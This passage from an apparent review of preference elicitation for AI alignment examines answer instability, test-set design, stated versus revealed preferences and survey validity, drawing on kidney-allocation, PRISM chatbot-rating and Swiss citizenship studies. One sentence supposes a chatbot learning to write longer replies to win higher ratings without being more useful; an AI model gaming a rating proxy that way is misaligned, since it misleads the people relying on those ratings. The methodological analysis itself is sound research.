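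People changed their answers more often when their fitted weights made the choice close, when they used more features, and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are more than random noise. But random error also makes people change their answers more often when a choice is close, so the association with close choices can't show which explanation is right.

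### Which people were hardest to predict

The researchers looked for different kinds of change by splitting the participants at the median twice, once by how stable their answers were and once by how similar their fitted models were across sessions.

| | Similar models | Changing models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unstable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

People with stable answers relied more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. People whose answers were unstable but whose models stayed similar between sessions kept using many features in much the same way. People whose answers and models were both unstable also used many features, but the importance of those features shifted between sessions. This group answered faster than the second.

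Most people fell into the top left or bottom right cell, as we would expect from random error alone. Someone who answers noisily gives different answers to repeated questions and also gives the learner different data in each session. The paper reports a strong correlation (0.74) between time and the total shift in feature importance among people who were unstable on both measures. But that total is a running sum of squared changes, so it can only rise, even if nobody's values change.

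The researchers then trained three kinds of model to predict people's answers. One was a neural network based on the Bradley-Terry model and fitted to each person separately. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, a language model they trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 did worse than the individually fitted models for every group.

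Part of these gaps in accuracy between groups is unavoidable. If one group gives its usual answer 95% of the time and another 85%, even perfect models of the two groups would differ in accuracy by 10 points. Comparing error rates across groups without accounting for the highest accuracy possible for each makes a model look worse than it is.

### Noise or a changed mind

The learner should average a changed answer with the others if the change is noise, but should probably discard the old answers if the respondent has changed their mind. Repeating a scenario both within and between sessions, as in this study, can help distinguish these cases. For a person with $s$ = 0.89 and constant values, two answers differ about 20% of the time, whether they are ten minutes or ten days apart. If this person changes their mind after the second session and then prefers the other patient just as consistently,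 two answers from the same session still differ about 20% of the time, but answers from before and after the change differ about 80% of the time.

Keswani and colleagues found some evidence of real change in preferences. Models fitted to two sessions agreed less when more time had passed between the sessions, though the correlation was only −0.12. Constant random error would reduce agreement equally however far apart the sessions were, so this is better evidence than the gap between real and simulated respondents in the earlier study. They also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. Among people who were unstable on both measures, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. The fitted increase was small, at most about 4 points between the 10th and 240th questions after the first session.

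A real change in how people answer may not be a change in their values. People who came to rely on one feature may have worked out what they cared about, which would make their later answers the better guide to their values. The earlier answers would be better if people had just become tired and fallen back on a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone can't show which happened. A designer could check whether people go back to using several features at the start of each new session. If they do, tiredness is a likely explanation, since two days' rest should cure it, though perhaps not boredom with the survey.

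Showing people their conflicting answers and asking which one they stand by could also help. But *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments in which annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their preferences, so a respondent might defend whichever answer the screen attributes to them. It would be safer to show both answers without saying which came first, and to ask for reasons before a decision.

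Chatbot developers can rarely run even the simplest of these checks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that raters for the widely used training datasets rarely see the same reply twice. The paper found some repeats in PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings, and sorted the inconsistent ones by likely cause, including having no real opinion, forming one on the spot, and measurement problems. It attributed only one case, about 2%, to instability in a genuine preference. This suggests that most inconsistency in such data is not a change of values, but the reason for it is hard to diagnose from the scores and text alone.

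### Unseen scenarios

How consistently people answer repeated questions limits how accurately a model can predict their answers. Testing the model on held-out scenarios measures its actual accuracy. Researchers usually set aside a random fifth or so of the answers for this test, which tends to overstate the model's accuracy because the test questions are just like the training questions.

A kidney survey might draw life-years (0, 5, 10, 20 or 25) and years waited (1, 3, 5 or 7) at random. Our respondent has weights of 0.2 per life-year and 0.3 per year waited. If the learner gets the first weight right but estimates the second at 0.1, a year of waiting counts for half a life-year instead of one and a half. That would be a serious error in allocating kidneys, but the two sets of weights favour different patients in only 4.5% of random pairs, mostly close calls. The true weights would predict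 82.9% of held-out answers and the wrong ones 82.1%, a difference that is easy to miss.

On a test made up only of pairs in which one patient would gain 5 more life-years and the other has waited 6 years longer, the true weights predict 69% of the answers and the wrong ones 31%. Twenty such answers would usually be enough to tell the models apart, but a survey with random pairs would need over 1,300 questions to include 20 of these pairs. A designer should therefore write some test questions by hand, choosing trade-offs that matter for the final decisions and on which plausible models disagree.

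Researchers sometimes drop close questions because the answers are unreliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare the same pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart. Their "slightly better" answers were so inconsistent that the paper tested its models only on pairs where someone had rated one reply "much better". This makes the test less noisy and raises its ceiling, the highest accuracy a model can reach, but it removes the questions that show where a person's preference switches from one option to the other. It would be more informative to keep the close pairs and report their ceiling separately.

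The way researchers divide the answers matters too:

- If a survey repeats scenarios, a random split puts copies of the same scenario in both the training and the test set. All copies should go on the same side.
- A random split also mixes answers from the same day. Keswani and colleagues used one for their overall error rates, but holding out whole later sessions is a better test of a system that will run for months.
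- A model of a whole population should face people who contributed nothing to the training data.

None of this helps if the survey leaves out the situations where the system will be used. The test set needs a realistic mix of patients for the same reason that the survey does.

Standard tests can also miss bad labels. *Aligning to Illusions* reports that reward models picked up the instability from swapped preferences without any visible change in the usual metrics. A designer can check for this problem by swapping a known share of the answers and seeing whether the test score falls. If it doesn't, a good score is weak evidence that the labels were right.

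### What people say matters to them

Another check is to ask people which features matter to them and compare their answers with the fitted weights. In the kidney study, participants who finished all five sessions scored and ranked the features. The gap between scores and fitted importance was largest for people with stable answers, who used few features but said that more mattered. How well the rankings matched the fitted importance did not differ in this way between people with more and less stable answers. The gap in scores suggests that even the most predictable people may be inaccurate about which features they use.

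*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) found a more striking mismatch. Fifty people who regularly handle email at work saw pairs of hypothetical emails and chose the one they would rather have an AI system help them answer. The emails were urgent or not, hard or easy to answer, from an important sender or not, and routine or novel. Each person judged 15 pairs and then ranked the four features.

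Participants ranked urgency first, but it had no overall correlation with which emails they chose. Effort had the strongest correlation, at 0.60. The researchers then compared three sets of weights.

| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
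| People's choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn from behaviour rather than from what users say. Several details weaken this conclusion.

The average ranks of urgency and effort were almost equal (2.06 and 2.18), so weights of 40% and 30% exaggerate the difference. The weights based on choices came from the same 750 answers that they then predicted, which gives them an unfair advantage. A model tested on held-out answers still beat the rankings, but with only 60.5% accuracy. The test also used only 16 emails, one for each combination of features, and a correlation of zero across 16 emails is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.5 to 0.5. The "behaviour" itself consisted of hypothetical choices.

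The way researchers measure a feature can also create a mismatch. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 chatbot replies in PRISM. The 1,396 participants first said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality and safety, and then rated up to four replies to the same message from 1 to 100. The strongest predictor of the ratings was length, which the survey had not asked about. Replies that were one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, other things being equal.

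Chen and colleagues first measured each quality with a simple count or score, such as the number of figures and capitalised words for factuality. People who prioritised a quality gave its measure hardly any more weight (0.09 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25). When the researchers instead used other participants' opinions of how well each chatbot did on that quality, the link between priorities and weights was clear, at 0.93 points. It disappeared when they matched priorities with the wrong qualities. People had described their priorities with some accuracy, but the simple counts and scores were poor measures of what they meant.

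Participants saw longer replies as more factual, so they may have rewarded length only because it usually came with something they valued. If so, a chatbot that learns to write longer replies could score well without being more useful. Participants' concrete requests were more informative than their abstract priorities. People who asked for shorter replies gave length less weight, even when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations.

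Information about the individual hardly improved predictions. A model of the whole group ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly. The most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 points, while a better group model raised it by 1.11. People seemed to differ in lasting ways, but a median of six conversations each was too few to estimate an individual's weights.

### Drawings and animations

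More realistic scenarios might bring answers closer to what people would want in real life. *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) compared two formats. One group of 103 people, mostly students, saw simple drawings of traffic situations, and another group of 101 saw 3D animations of them. Both groups also read a description, then rated from 1 to 5 how relevant ten considerations were to what the vehicle should do.

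In scenes with little risk of injury, the average rating for avoiding damage to the car was 3.8 with drawings and 3.1 with animations. Ratings for physical harm and people's vulnerability were somewhat higher with animations. Gros and colleagues describe the animation group as more utilitarian, meaning more concerned with reducing total harm. That label doesn't fit all their findings, because this group also gave more weight to social status and to whether a pedestrian was to blame.

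The animations may have changed what people believed about the scenes rather than what they valued. Among people who saw drawings, 60% correctly judged the low-risk scenes to be low-risk, compared with 50% of those who saw animations. Someone who expects a pedestrian to be hurt will care less about damage to the paintwork. Stating the chance of injury in both formats would help separate the two explanations.

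The study can't show which feature of the animations made the difference, because the animations added movement, colour, depth and background detail all at once. The researchers also tested the two groups about a year apart instead of assigning people at random. Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only that the formats differ, not which one is closer to people's real decisions.

### Hypothetical and real choices

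Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held secret ballots on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants, which left an unusually good record of real decisions. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant, so researchers know what information they had. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) used the same seven applicant features in a survey of 1,979 citizens from those municipalities. Each person judged applicants in one of five formats, which varied in whether they used text or a table, showed one or two applicants, and forced a choice between them.

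In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The most accurate survey format was a table showing two applicants, each of whom the respondent could accept or reject. Its estimates were within 2 percentage points of the real effects on average. A paragraph about one applicant looked much more like the original leaflet but was less accurate, so copying the look of the real decision isn't always best.

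This was a hard test because more than ten years had passed since the votes and respondents had an obvious reason to hide prejudice. But an average error of 2 percentage points is small only compared with the effect of origin. High education changed the real rejection rate by 3 points, so a 2-point error could make that effect look like 5 points or 1.

A German study had a much worse result. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 fictitious applications to employers offering apprenticeships. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to judge very similar applicants in a survey, which 480 completed. A Turkish name reduced the chance of a real interview by 7 points but made no difference in the survey. Dropping out of university had no significant effect on the real applications but had a negative effect of 5 points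 in the survey. Survey answers matched real behavior no better among employers who took their time or showed little tendency to give socially acceptable answers.

The two studies differ in many ways, so it is hard to say why one survey succeeded and the other failed. Swiss voters could reject an applicant without breaking any professional rule, while employers know that ethnic discrimination is illegal. Real interviews also take up employers' time, unlike hypothetical ones. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* notes that intentions may match behaviour more closely when little is at stake for the person deciding.

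People's behaviour is not necessarily the right standard for an AI system that should act on their values. An employer may sincerely believe that names shouldn't matter and still favour German ones when sorting applications. A model trained on the survey would then be closer to the employer's values than one trained on the real decisions. But if the employer was only pretending, the survey answers reflected what seemed socially acceptable rather than the employer's values. Forster and Neugebauer recommend using such surveys to study judgments and attitudes, their original purpose, rather than to predict behaviour.

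Kidney allocation has no equivalent of the Swiss ballots, because the public doesn't vote on individual patients. The nearest substitute is to show respondents the policy their answers lead to alongside an alternative, and ask which they would accept. Johnston and colleagues did this at the end of their COVID-19 survey.
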